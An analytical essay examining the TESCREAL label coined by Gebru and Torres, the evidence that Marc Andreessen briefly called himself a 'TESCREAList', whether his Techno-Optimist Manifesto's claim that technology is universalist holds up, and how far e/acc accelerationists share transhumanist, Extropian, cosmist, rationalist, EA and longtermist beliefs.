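# Accelerationists, the TESCREAL Label and the Claim That Technology Serves Everyone

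## What is TESCREAL, and did accelerationists adopt the name?

TESCREAL is an acronym for seven overlapping schools of futurist thought: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, Effective Altruism and longtermism. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres introduced it in 2023 as a term of criticism. They argue that the seven form a single tradition with roots in twentieth-century eugenics, and that this tradition largely explains why technology companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. A person who holds TESCREAL ideas is called a TESCREAList.

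Critics normally apply the TESCREAL label to other people, but one accelerationist, Marc Andreessen, reportedly used it for himself. Andreessen co-wrote Mosaic, an early web browser, and co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. He is among the most prominent supporters of accelerationism, the view that people should deliberately speed up technological development, especially of AI. Torres reported in a June 2023 Truthdig article, *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, that Andreessen's Twitter profile had for a while included the word "TESCREAList". The claim that accelerationists adopted their critics' label rests on that report.

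### The seven ideologies

The letters follow, roughly, the order in which the movements appeared from the late 1980s onwards.

- Transhumanism is the project of re-engineering human beings through technology into "posthumans", who might live indefinitely or have far greater intelligence.
- Extropianism was the first organised form of transhumanism, libertarian in its politics and committed to "perpetual progress".
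- Singularitarianism is the expectation that technological change will outrun human comprehension, perhaps because AI systems improve themselves, and that this "Singularity" will open a new era.
- Cosmism, in its modern form, looks forward to people merging with machines, uploading their minds and eventually re-engineering space and time.
- Rationalism, with a capital R, is the movement around the website LessWrong, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009 and whose members try to reason better.
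- Effective Altruism (EA) applies calculations of expected value to ethics, to work out where a donation or a career will do the most good.
- Longtermism, which emerged from EA, is the view that improving the far future is among the most important moral aims, because most of the people who could ever exist would live there.

Definitions vary. In Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay hostile to the label, Ozy Brennan defines Extropianism by the settlement of space and the creation of posthuman minds, while Torres stresses free markets. Torres also defines a TESCREAList in two ways in the same Truthdig article, first as someone who endorses "most or all" of the bundle and later as anyone with links to more than one of the seven ideologies. The second definition is much broader, and under it a person could truthfully accept the name while rejecting half the list.

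### The eugenics claim

Gebru and Torres made their full case in an academic paper. In a summary on *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a web page of Gebru's research institute, DAIR, they write that the values behind much of the pursuit of AGI are "rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century".

Gebru and Torres start their argument from a history of eugenics in two waves, which Jaiswal (2025) summarises in *The TESCREAL Bundle* for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. The first wave began with Francis Galton in the decades after Darwin and declined in the 1970s. Its supporters wanted to improve the "human stock" by controlling reproduction, so that people with traits they prized would have more children and people they judged unfit would have none. The second wave came in the 1990s, when genetic engineering and biotechnology made it conceivable to alter human beings within a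 single generation. Second-wave writers disown the prejudices of the first, but Gebru and Torres doubt this disavowal and offer the TESCREAL bundle as their main example.

Gebru and Torres link the TESCREAL ideologies to eugenics through transhumanism. Julian Huxley, an early transhumanist, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. In Truthdig, Torres treats Extropianism, singularitarianism and cosmism as variants of transhumanism, and traces a line from transhumanism through Rationalism and EA to longtermism. Gebru and Torres also offer evidence that eugenic attitudes survive, such as a preoccupation with IQ across the bundle. As an example, Torres cites a passage in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a leading transhumanist, worried that people of less intellectual achievement might have more children and so, over a long period, make the species "less brainy but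 more fertile".

Anyone who hopes for a posthuman civilisation among the stars has a reason to want superintelligent machines, which look like the shortest route to it. Wealthy people with these hopes, including Andreessen according to Gebru and Torres, have put tens of billions of dollars into TESCREAL causes. Gebru and Torres think the result is already dangerous, even without AGI, because engineers can test a system built for a defined purpose but can't design adequate tests for one that is supposed to do everything. Jaiswal reports that they want researchers to build "well-defined, well-scoped systems" instead.

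The firmest parts of this case are Huxley's presidency and the movement of people between LessWrong, EA and longtermism, which are both matters of record. Ancestry is weak evidence about present belief, because movements often drop what their founders thought, so the case depends mostly on the passages about IQ and fertility. The causal claim about AGI is even harder to establish. Torres concedes that Microsoft and Google also want AGI for the money, and Gebru and Torres accept that many people who work on it do not share the ideology. This leaves open how much the ideas add to the profit motive.

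### Accelerationism and e/acc

Accelerationism is older than the current AI boom. Its best-known theorist is the British philosopher Nick Land, who described capitalism and technology as a runaway process and has written of the human species disintegrating once AI improves far enough. In *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* (Truthdig, December 2023), Torres calls Land a far-right racist. Torres finds "some connection" between Land's accelerationism and the newer movement that uses the word, but credits that movement to someone else.

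Effective accelerationism, usually written e/acc, is associated with Guillaume Verdon, a former quantum computing engineer at Google who went on to found an AI hardware company. In late 2023, Forbes identified him as the person behind the account "Beff Jezos", a play on the name of Amazon's founder, which had some 67,000 followers by then. In *E/acc rising*, Santiago Cortés dates the movement's canonical texts on the newsletter platform Substack back to July 2022. Its supporters call it leaderless. The name is a riff on "effective altruism", and when an interviewer asked Verdon what "effective" meant, he talked about finding the actions with the highest impact on the growth of civilisation, which is very much how effective altruists talk.

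Verdon bases his case for acceleration on thermodynamics. The universe tends towards maximum entropy, or disorder, and he argues that life arose because living things speed this up by turning usable energy into unusable energy. On his account, intelligent creatures do this more efficiently, companies and markets more efficiently still, and a civilisation spread across many galaxies would do it most efficiently of all. Verdon concludes that people should help the process along by climbing the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by whether they use the energy of a planet, a star or a whole galaxy. He sees building AGI as probably the best way to do that.

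Torres objects in Truthdig that Verdon relies on a speculative theory by the physicist Jeremy England, and that England never extended it to economics. Torres also points out that what the universe tends to do doesn't tell us what people ought to do. This second objection is enough to defeat the argument as stated. It probably matters little to the movement's size, though, because people can put "e/acc" in a profile without having any view on entropy. Daniel Bashir, an engineer and editor whom Santiago Cortés interviewed, had watched the label spread across Twitter profiles, and the people he described cared most about their status as founders and "builders".

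### The record of Andreessen's profile

The acronym was in use well before the paper about it was published. At *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a public Truthdig event with Gebru and Torres, the magazine's publisher recalled that the two coined it while Torres was curating a series on eugenics there. Gebru used it often on social media, and by May 2023 writers in the Financial Times and The Washington Spectator were using it too. The paper came out on 14 April 2024 in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*, a special issue of First Monday. So Andreessen was probably not responding to the academic argument when he adopted the word. He would have seen it in posts and press articles, mostly by people who disliked what it stood for.

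In a Truthdig article on 15 June 2023, Torres wrote that Andreessen's profile had for a while read "cyberpunk activist; embracer of variance; TESCREAList". Torres gives no dates, but the past tense implies that Andreessen had already changed it. If so, the profile had that wording for a few months at most, between the first appearance of the acronym in early 2023 and the middle of June. Later in the article, Torres writes that Andreessen had also put a term for AI accelerationists next to "TESCREAList", but the quoted line contains no such term. Either Andreessen edited the profile more than once or Torres quoted only part of it.

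Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", a declaration of faith in technology and markets, followed four months later, on 16 October. Jones (2023) covered it for Fortune the same day in *Marc Andreessen just dropped a ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’*. The manifesto is about 5,200 words long (Fortune, 2023) and does not use the term "TESCREAL". In November, on the weekend after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, Andreessen was using "e/acc" on X (formerly Twitter). Around the start of December, both Torres and Santiago Cortés noted that "e/acc" was in Andreessen's profile.

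Two separate witnesses support Andreessen's use of "e/acc", but only one supports his use of "TESCREAList", and later accounts add less evidence than they seem to. The media scholar Ethan Zuckerman wrote in Prospect in January 2024 that Andreessen had "embraced" the term. Zuckerman gives no source for this, though he cites Torres elsewhere in the column. An online search for Andreessen now turns up the unqualified statement that he has described himself as a "tescrealist", with a footnote that leads to Zuckerman. The Center for Genetics and Society, which reposted the opening of Torres's 2023 article, repeats the quotation. None of these accounts includes a comment from Andreessen.

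The only first-hand witness is therefore Torres, who helped coin the word and opposes Andreessen's politics. There is still good reason to believe the report. The profile was public, and a false quotation from such a well-known account would have been easy to contradict at the time. The phrase "embracer of variance" in the middle of the quotation is better evidence. It would have meant little to most readers in June, but in October Andreessen's manifesto listed "embracing variance" among his beliefs, which Torres could not have predicted. The match does not prove that "TESCREAList" appeared beside the phrase, but it makes an invented or garbled quotation much less likely.

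### Sincere, ironic or defiant

It is less clear why Andreessen wrote the profile. He may have meant it as a sincere statement of belief, and some of his writing at the time supports that reading. In an essay that Torres quotes in Truthdig, he looked forward to AI that would augment human intelligence, cure every disease and take people to other stars, and he called developing it a moral obligation. Torres considers such hopes central to the TESCREAL bundle. Andreessen also repeated "embracing variance" in his manifesto, which shows that he meant at least one of the three items in the profile.

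Andreessen might sincerely have held several of the seven views in the acronym, but he can hardly have held all of them. Its last letters stand for effective altruism (EA) and longtermism. Longtermists within EA raised much of the worry about AI catastrophe, and by October Andreessen was listing "existential risk", the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential, among the enemies of progress.

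Accelerationists may also have adopted the name ironically. A venture capitalist on Meta's board who calls himself a "cyberpunk activist" is at least half joking. The Twitter users who shared these labels treated them partly as a game. By late 2023, e/acc alone had at least seven named offshoots, and Santiago Cortés quotes one user who described the practice as "pronouns for tech people". TESCREAL was an obvious label to play with, since it has seven parts and even its inventors call it clunky.

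Andreessen seems most likely to have put "TESCREAList" in his profile to defy his critics and mock them, though he could still believe much of what the first few letters stand for. In the spring of 2023 it was a critics' word, and Gebru was using it regularly on the same platform. Adopting it there told the critics that their accusation did not sting, which suits a man whom Zuckerman calls "combative" in Prospect. Mockery would also explain why the word disappeared so soon, since a taunt goes stale quickly, and why it is missing from the manifesto, where Andreessen could choose a name for his own side and chose "techno-optimist". This reading is an inference from tone and timing, and a single remark from Andreessen could overturn it.

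### Was there a wider reclaiming?

There is no evidence that e/acc supporters widely called themselves TESCREALists, as groups sometimes do with a hostile name. Santiago Cortés surveyed the labels technologists were giving themselves and each other in late 2023: effective altruists, doomers (who expect AI to end humanity), "decels" (who want to slow technology down), "safetycels" (who want to put safety first) and e/acc with its offshoots. She found "e/acc" in the profiles of Andreessen, the investor Garry Tan and many ordinary users, but she does not mention TESCREAL. One article's omission proves little, and smaller accounts may well have used the name in posts that no journalist recorded. Still, Andreessen is the only person documented as adopting it, and he used it for a few months.

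Neither the spread of the name "e/acc" nor the movement's use of older futurist vocabulary shows that accelerationists adopted the TESCREAL label. Supporters invented "e/acc" themselves, and it plays only on the name of the effective altruists. Torres documents the older vocabulary at length in Truthdig. Verdon named his company Extropic, after a word the Extropians had popularised three decades earlier. He has said that e/acc adds "pinches of cosmism" to accelerationism, he speaks of a "transhumanist path forward", and the movement's texts describe a coming "technocapital singularity". Giulio Prisco, himself a cosmist, has welcomed e/acc as a new instance of the same spirit.

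These borrowings are good evidence of where e/acc gets its ideas, but not evidence that anyone reclaimed an insult. Transhumanists, Extropians and cosmists had used those names for themselves long before Gebru and Torres combined the initials into TESCREAL. Verdon could have picked up every one of the words without hearing of the acronym, which did not exist when the first e/acc texts went online in July 2022.

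## What does the manifesto mean by calling technology universalist, and is it right?

Andreessen calls technology "universalist" in a short paragraph late in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He writes that technology doesn't care about a person's race, religion, sexuality, national origin, political views, or even height and hair. He calls the people who build it a "virtual United Nations of talent" and adds that "anyone with a positive attitude and a cheap laptop can contribute".

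That paragraph is only about who can take part. Elsewhere in the manifesto, Andreessen argues that technology and free markets will bring abundance to everyone, and that markets should guide what people build. His universalism therefore divides into participation (anyone can take part), benefit (everyone gains) and decision (everyone has a say), though he does not draw this division himself and leaves decisions mostly to markets.

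He is largely right that anyone can take part in ordinary software, but wrong about the frontier of AI. He has a good case that technology makes most people better off in the long run, but he does not show that it does so for everyone. His case is weakest on who decides, because a market gives people a say in proportion to their money.

### Participation

Ordinary software comes close to Andreessen's description. A programmer with an old laptop and an internet connection can publish an app, or repair a free program that millions of people use, without anyone needing to know where she lives. Andreessen's own life fits too. Nine days after the manifesto came out, he and his co-founder Ben Horowitz answered questions about it on their firm's podcast, in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2023). TechCrunch had asked in a headline when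 Andreessen last talked to a poor person. Horowitz replied that Andreessen grew up in a tiny Wisconsin town, went to bad public schools and got no money from home (transcript by StationLM, 2026). Horowitz also granted that "the odds are harder for some than others", though he thought success starts with believing in it.

Building a frontier AI model, one of the most capable of its time, takes far more than a laptop. According to figures in The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, signed deals for computing power averaging $47 billion a month, enough to buy more than 150 million $300 laptops each month. Some of this computing will serve customers rather than train new models, but a newcomer would still need enormous sums to compete. Andreessen himself said on the podcast in 2023 that modern AI needed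 so much capital that universities couldn't afford it.

National origin also matters, because governments control who can buy the best chips. The Information reported in September 2026 that G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, was considering American ownership to protect its access to AI chips, after years of US suspicion about its ties to China.

Defenders of the cheap-laptop argument can reply that most people don't need to train a frontier model, because they can build on someone else's. The developers of "open-weight" models publish the trained parameters so other people can download, run and adapt them. The best of these models are Chinese and trail the leading closed ones by some months. Small ones run on a laptop, and a programmer who needs a larger one can rent a server by the hour or pay a company for access to a closed model. On the podcast, Horowitz offers open-source AI as a remedy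 for monopoly. He says Google invented most of the new AI technology but was "a little bit asleep at the wheel" when OpenAI released GPT.

This reply justifies much of the participation claim. A small team in a poor country can now build a product on a system that cost billions to develop. But the team depends on what a few companies choose to release and on what terms, and those companies can keep their next model closed. Horowitz's example of a successful challenger is also less encouraging than it sounds, because OpenAI had raised billions of dollars by then.

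Many people do not yet use AI. Microsoft estimates the share of working-age people in each country who have used a generative AI product during a given period. The table shows its estimates for 2025, from Microsoft (2026), and for early 2026, from a later report by Microsoft (2026). The latest world figure comes from IT-Online, a South African news site.

| Period | World | Global North | Global South | Gap between North and South |
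|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 15.1% | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 points |
| Second half of 2025 | 16.3% | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 points |
| First quarter of 2026 | 17.8% | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 points |

AI use is growing in both groups of countries, but faster in the richer one. The United Arab Emirates ranked first of 147 economies in early 2026, with 70.1%. The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, ranked 21st with 31.3%, and South Africa ranked 46th with 23.1%. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the measure, found a strong correlation between AI use and GDP.

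Microsoft estimates these figures by scaling up usage data from its own platforms. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that coverage is thin in Russia, Iran and parts of China. The measure also counts anyone who has used a chatbot, which is a much lower bar than contributing to technology. The Emirates have the highest rate of use in the world, but the Emirati company G42 still had to worry about its access to chips.

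Language is an obstacle as well as money. Microsoft credits part of the recent growth in Asia to better performance in Asian languages, with the largest changes in South Korea, Thailand and Japan. Before those improvements, a Thai speaker had less useful tools than an English speaker with an identical laptop. The growth in Asia suggests that developers are closing some of these gaps, but they have to decide to do it.

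### Benefit

Andreessen's main argument that everyone gains from technology is that it lowers prices. New technology lets companies make more with less, he argues, and competition forces them to pass the savings on. A lower price works like a pay rise for anyone who buys the product, and since everyone buys things, everyone gains. He quotes Andy Warhol's remark that the President and a bum on the corner drink the same Coke, and adds, "Same for the browser, the smartphone, the chatbot."

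On the podcast Andreessen goes further and argues that free markets help the poorest most. He recalls 1990s fears of a "digital divide" between people who could afford computers and people who couldn't. By 2023, he says, more people had smartphones and internet access than had electricity or running water at home. He gives no source, and the comparison with electricity looks wrong, because about a third of the world's people were offline that year while only around one in ten lacked electricity. But phones did become cheap enough to reach billions of people, and his argument depends on that.

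Falling prices help only people who can afford the product once the price has fallen, and they may not make up for a lost wage. Andreessen replies that markets pay workers according to what they produce, so technology that raises productivity also raises wages. This is a good argument about a tool that makes a worker more productive, but a poor one about a machine that does the job without her, because her work may then be worth less. Chatbots also differ from Coke in that AI companies charge more for better models and heavier use.

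The most egalitarian passage in the manifesto is about energy. Andreessen wants to raise everyone to "the energy consumption level we have", then increase "our" energy a thousandfold, and then do the same for everyone else. He proposes to do this with nuclear fission and later fusion. The aim is universal, but "we" are plainly the people of rich countries. If the steps happened in that order, they would for a time use a thousand times as much energy as everyone else. He also doesn't explain how poor countries would pay for the reactors.

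Andreessen's most precise evidence comes from the economist William Nordhaus. According to the manifesto, Nordhaus has shown that the creators of a technology capture only about 2% of its economic value and the other 98% goes to society. Andreessen concludes that innovation in a market system is "inherently philanthropic, by a 50:1 ratio".

Nordhaus (2005), in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, estimated that companies keep as profit only a minuscule fraction, about 2%, of what society gains from their innovations. That figure is an average across American businesses outside farming from 1948 to 2001, when competitors could copy many innovations fairly quickly. AI companies may keep more if few rivals can afford to copy them, or less if open-weight models drive prices down.

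Even if the 2% holds for AI, it doesn't settle who gets the rest. Suppose a new technology creates $100 of value and the innovator keeps $2. The richer and poorer halves of the population might get $49 each, or the richer half might get $97 and the poorer half $1. Nordhaus's estimate fits both outcomes, because he divides the gains only between producers and everyone else. It would even fit an outcome in which the richer half gained $108 and the poorer half lost $10 because machines had replaced them at work, since the total is still $98. So Andreessen can't use the estimate to show that everyone gains.

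In *‘Techno-Optimism’ is Not Something You Should Believe In* (Current Affairs, 2023), Jag Bhalla and Nathan Robinson focus on distribution, complaining that Andreessen never asks whom growth is for. He cites the Green Revolution and vaccines as technologies that solved problems. Both worked, but many people went without them. Bhalla and Robinson write that 2.37 billion people lack adequate food although the world produces enough calories for everyone, and that rich countries hoarded Covid vaccines and refused to waive the patents, which researchers have linked to more than a million avoidable deaths.

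Bhalla and Robinson also use figures from the World Inequality Database. They write that personal income worldwide grew by $37 trillion between 2009 and 2019, with 24% going to the richest tenth of people and 0.07% to the poorest tenth. The average gain was about $1,800 a year for someone in the richest tenth and $5 for someone in the poorest. A gain of $5 is very weak evidence of abundance for all. But the remaining 76% or so of the growth went to the eight-tenths of humanity in between, whom Bhalla and Robinson don't discuss. The figures also cover the whole economy, so they don't show how much of the pattern is due to technology.

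James Pethokoukis, who had just published a techno-optimist book of his own, thinks such critics misunderstand economics. In *Critics of Marc Andreessen's Techno-Optimist Manifesto fail basic economics*, Pethokoukis (2023) describes an "Arrow of Prosperity" in which technological progress raises productivity, productivity drives growth, and growth raises everyone's income in the long run. He quotes Paul Krugman, who is no libertarian, on how much productivity matters. Most economists would accept nearly all of this, and it is a fair answer to anyone who thinks growth does nothing for the poor. The doubtful step is from growth to "everyone", because a country's average income can rise for decades while some of its people get no richer.

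Andreessen leaves room for redistribution. He rejects a universal basic income, which he thinks would turn people into "zoo animals", but he sees no conflict between profits and "a social welfare system that protects the vulnerable". With enough redistribution, everyone could gain, but how much to redistribute is a political choice rather than a market outcome.

### Decision

Andreessen takes his case for leaving decisions to markets from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that useful knowledge is scattered among millions of people. A farmer knows her own soil and a shopkeeper knows what his customers ask for, but no central planner could collect all this knowledge. Prices make collecting it unnecessary. When more people want something, its price rises, and producers make more of it without having to find out why. Applied to technology, this means that people choose for themselves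 which products to buy, without needing a committee's approval.

This is a strong argument against planning a whole economy, but a much weaker one against a single safety rule or tax, which leaves most choices to buyers and sellers. Markets also don't give people an equal say. Someone with $10,000 to spend has a hundred times the influence of someone with $100, and Bhalla and Robinson object that markets distribute goods by ability to pay rather than by need. People who live beside a data centre, or whose employer replaces them with software, may have no say as buyers. Frontier AI is also an awkward case for Hayek's admirers, because a few companies decide what to build and the public chooses among the results.

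Andreessen's answer to concentrated power is more competition. "Markets prevent monopolies and cartels," he writes in the manifesto. But on the podcast he says that in most American industries a few companies hold overwhelming market share and have an "incestuous relationship" with the government, sometimes writing their own regulations. He blames the regulations and wants freer markets. If he is right about the cause, deregulation would spread power more widely. But if companies dominate AI because computing is so expensive, deregulation alone won't do much to spread it, and the size of Anthropic's deals makes that explanation plausible.

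He doesn't want inventors to rule either. On the podcast he recalls that President Truman sent the physicist Robert Oppenheimer away when Oppenheimer agonised over the atomic bomb, and argues that the decision belonged to the elected president, "not the guy who invented the thing". He says technologists should be humble about social questions. This is a partly democratic view of technology, but it is easy to miss in the manifesto, where he attacks "statism" and the precautionary principle (holding back a new technology until there is reason to think it safe).

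In the manifesto, Andreessen calls techno-optimism "a material philosophy, not a political philosophy". Meyer (2023) rejected that description the next day in a Fortune article, *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*. Meyer has the stronger argument, at least on politics, since "mostly markets" is a political answer to the political question of who should control a powerful technology.

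### America, the enemies and "a form of murder"

Two paragraphs after he calls technology universalist, Andreessen writes that "America and her allies should be strong and not weak". He argues that economic, cultural and military strength all come from technological strength, and that liberal democracies that fall behind will lose to their "autocratic rivals". Drezner, in *Regarding "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto"*, finds nothing objectionable in this and observes that similar paragraphs have appeared in foreign-policy essays for a century. One can also defend it as universalism, on the ground that open societies need protection to stay open. But a military lead is only worth having if rivals lack it, so at least this benefit of technology can't belong to everyone. Ironically, China, one of those rivals, now produces the best open-weight models, which do more than most things to make the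 cheap laptop useful.

Andreessen's list of enemies is harder to reconcile with an open society. He says the enemies are "not bad people – but rather bad ideas", and he invites everyone to join him. The ideas include "tech ethics", "trust and safety", "social responsibility" and the "Sustainable Development Goals". All the members of the United Nations adopted those goals in 2015, and they include ending poverty and giving everyone access to modern energy, which Andreessen also wants. He could share the goals and still reject the UN's way of pursuing them, but he doesn't make that distinction. Instead he suggests that people who hold these ideas suffer from "ressentiment", a mixture of resentment and rage that has given them mistaken values. The list would include the profession of someone who works on bias in AI systems, even if she owned a cheap laptop and had a positive attitude.

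Horowitz said on the podcast that some of the more thoughtful critics had misread the manifesto as a call to let technology run wild. In his view, Andreessen was only asking whether people will keep doing new things and fix the problems as they arise, or stop new technologies early, as they did with nuclear power. Many of the critics could accept part of this much milder position. But it doesn't fit everything in the manifesto, where Andreessen writes that any slowing of AI "will cost lives", and that deaths an AI could have prevented, had someone not stopped it from existing, are "a form of murder".

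The concern behind that line is universal in a sense, since a late cure fails whoever needs it. But Andreessen counts only the deaths that delay would cause, not those that a faster, less careful rollout might cause. His accusation also leaves little room for a public that would rather go slowly, because voters who chose a delay would be choosing murder. Bhalla and Robinson write that lives lost to slower AI are speculative, whereas the deaths of people who couldn't pay for food or medicine are well documented and, by Andreessen's logic, are mass murder by markets. The comparison doesn't prove that markets are murderous, but if letting people die preventable deaths is murder, the charge applies to a company that withholds a vaccine patent as much as to a regulator who delays an AI model.

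## Do accelerationists hold the beliefs that the label describes?

Accelerationists hold many of the transhumanist, extropian, singularitarian and cosmist beliefs that TESCREAL covers, but few of the rationalist and effective altruist ones. They share longtermists' hopes for a vast future civilisation, but not their fear that AI will prevent it. Andreessen mostly writes about markets and prices, with space settlement as a distant goal, while Verdon bases his argument on the physics of the universe and is willing to see machines replace human beings.

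### The seven ideologies compared

Andreessen endorses only part of transhumanism in the manifesto. He says he believes in "Augmented Intelligence" as much as in artificial intelligence, and he expects people to form "symbiotic relationships with machines". But his examples of the result are companies and networks. Under the heading "Becoming Technological Supermen", he recommends technical education and practical skills. He never mentions uploading minds or living forever.

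Verdon goes much further. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a founding text from July 2022, he and a colleague say they have no special loyalty to biological life, and they criticize transhumanism as too attached to the human form. Torres replies in Truthdig that most transhumanists have no such attachment, and quotes the longtermist philosopher Toby Ord's warning that preserving humanity as it is could squander its potential. Torres seems to be right, so Verdon is a transhumanist in substance. Verdon has come close to saying so himself. According to diyhpl.us' *Twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), a transcript of an online conversation, he came to e/acc from physics with a "cosmic posthumanist/transhumanist bent".

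Extropianism fits both men best. Like the Extropians, they want free markets and endless progress. Extropians also proposed a "proactionary principle", which weighs the harm of not building a technology as well as the harm of building it. Torres connects this to Andreessen's claim that slowing AI leads to deaths. Giulio Prisco, who took part in the Extropians' mailing lists, sees the same likeness. In *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*, published in Turing Church, he writes that e/acc is "really about all the things we used to discuss" on those lists, including biotechnology, mind uploading and space. The comparison is fairly safe because an admirer and a hostile critic both make it.

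Andreessen takes a central idea of singularitarianism from the futurist Ray Kurzweil, whose Law of Accelerating Returns holds that each technological advance speeds up the next. Andreessen defines accelerationism as the deliberate effort to fulfil this law, and predicts an "intelligence takeoff". But he does not predict a Singularity, since he also believes that "change only happens on the margin" and rejects both utopia and apocalypse. Verdon wants to hasten a "technocapital singularity". This matches Yudkowsky's 2000 definition of singularitarianism, quoted in Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026), as the belief that the Singularity is good and that "we should help make it happen".

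Andreessen and Verdon share the cosmists' wish to settle space. Andreessen thinks the world's population could reach 50 billion and then grow far beyond that on other planets. Modern cosmists also want to merge with machines and redesign whole galaxies, but Andreessen proposes neither. Verdon welcomes merging with machines, though he says e/acc has only "pinches of cosmism".

Rationalism fits accelerationists badly. Andreessen praises the scientific method and free inquiry, but so do many people who aren't rationalists. His manifesto ends with a list of 56 "patron saints" that includes Kurzweil, Nick Land and Verdon's Beff Jezos account, but not Yudkowsky. Verdon disagrees with rationalism more deeply. Rationalists try to reason their way to better decisions, but he and his colleague argue that civilisation is too complex for any model a human could understand, and that competition will therefore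 work better than deliberate control.

Effective Altruism describes accelerationists little better. Andreessen shares the movement's concern for strangers but not its calculations. He borrows the economist David Friedman's idea that people do things for others out of love, money or force, and argues that the economy should run on money because "Love doesn't scale". Verdon speaks of an "emergent altruism" that arises from competition. According to diyhpl.us, he also said in the 2023 conversation that he and his friends had bonded by "ripping on EAs and AI safety". So e/acc borrowed from EA's language while its founders were defining themselves in opposition to the movement.

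Longtermism is harder to judge. Andreessen writes that "We owe the past, and the future", and he wants an enormous future population. But he puts "existential risk" first among the names for what he calls a "demoralization campaign" against technology, and he defends AI mainly by pointing to deaths it could prevent. Torres argues that Andreessen fears existential risk as much as longtermists do, but thinks it comes from the people who want to slow technology down. Andreessen's claim that stagnation ends in "collapse, and ultimately death" gives this some support. Still, most political movements think their opponents will ruin the future. Longtermists also make a moral claim about how much the far future matters, which Andreessen doesn't make. Verdon is closer to them, since he thinks about the whole future of life in the universe and wants to "minimize existential risk to life itself".

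### Verdon's argument from physics

Verdon's argument for acceleration has five steps in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*:

1. Matter tends to rearrange itself into forms that capture more free energy (energy available to do work) and turn it into entropy. Verdon takes this from Jeremy England's theory of "dissipative adaptation".
2. Living things do this well, and many copies do it faster than one, so physics favours replication and evolution.
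3. Intelligence helps living things find energy and other resources, so physics favours intelligence too.
4. Companies and states are "meta-organisms" that compete for resources. Markets send resources to the ones most useful to civilisation, which makes capitalism a form of intelligence.
5. People should help the process along. They should build more intelligent machines and spread beyond the solar system, because most free energy lies out there.

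Verdon sums up the practical goal as climbing the Kardashev scale of energy use.

The physics in step 1 supports less than he needs. He and his colleague cite a result known as a fluctuation theorem, which in simple form is

P(forward) / P(reverse) = e^(ΔS/k)

Here P(forward) is the probability of a microscopic process, P(reverse) is the probability of the same process running backwards, ΔS is the entropy it produces and k is Boltzmann's constant. The more entropy a process produces, the exponentially less likely it is to reverse. Verdon concludes that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter uses more energy. But the formula compares a process only with its own reversal, not with other possible futures, so it can't show that a galactic civilisation is more likely than a quiet planet.

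Verdon and his colleague also borrow a theorem from the biologist Ronald Fisher, who showed that natural selection raises a population's average fitness faster when fitness varies more. They argue that regulation suppresses variety and so slows progress. Andreessen's phrase "embracer of variance" probably comes from this part of e/acc. The analogy has a serious gap, though. Selection improves a population only if the fitter members survive when the less fit fail, and longtermists fear a technology whose worst version might kill everyone.

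Torres's objection would still apply even if the physics were sound, because the first four steps are claims about what happens and only the fifth is a claim about what people ought to do. A commenter on the original post made the same point with a story about a doctor who won't treat a middle-aged woman's cancer, explaining that the "will of the universe" is for the nutrients in her body to return to the ecosystem.

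Verdon does not appear to have published a reply, but his text suggests two. The first is that civilisations that grow will outcompete those that hold back. This is a forecast, so it doesn't give anyone a duty to pursue growth. If growth will win anyway, there is also little need to campaign for it.

He would have a better reply if he added the moral premise that life and consciousness are good and the universe should contain more of them. He already seems to rely on such a premise. Early in the argument, life turns free energy into entropy, but by the end civilisation is turning that energy into "utility". Nobody wants entropy for its own sake, and a forest fire produces it much faster than living trees do. The moral premise makes the conclusion much more reasonable, but the conclusion then depends mostly on that premise and very little on thermodynamics. The premise is also very close to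 what longtermists believe.

### Torres's "family dispute"

In December 2023, Torres argued in Truthdig that e/acc and longtermism are having a "family dispute". Torres imagines a map of ideologies five feet square, with e/acc and effective altruism (EA) about an inch apart and AI ethics, the study of present harms such as bias and labour exploitation, three feet from both. By "EA" Torres mainly means longtermists, since many effective altruists work on poverty or animal welfare instead.

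The two camps share aims. William MacAskill, who co-founded EA, writes that if future people are sufficiently well off, a civilisation twice as large is twice as good. E/acc's founders call for "pro-population growth policies". Both camps fear technological stagnation and hope to spread consciousness through space. Ord has proposed adding a level to the Kardashev scale for a civilisation that uses the energy of the whole universe. Torres also cites the words that Verdon took from older movements, including the name of his company, Extropic. Verdon said in a 2023 interview that EA and e/acc "align on quite a few things".

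Torres accepts that the camps differ over the risk from AGI and the role of government. Verdon puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AGI at "zero or near zero", while many longtermists think a badly designed AGI would kill everyone. Longtermists therefore want governments to regulate AGI research, and some want a pause or a ban. Accelerationists think regulation would only delay the benefits. They expect that many good AGIs would stop a dangerous one, so they want developers to release their systems openly. Torres compares this to the National Rifle Association's argument that a good guy with a gun stops a bad guy with a gun.

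The disagreement about government comes largely from the disagreement about risk. Rob Bensinger, who works at Yudkowsky's research institute, was once asked on Twitter what to call an e/acc who makes exceptions for things like nuclear weapons, bioweapons and AI-enabled warfare. He answered "doomer". Yudkowsky's institute began with the mission of accelerating progress towards AI, and he later changed his mind about the danger.

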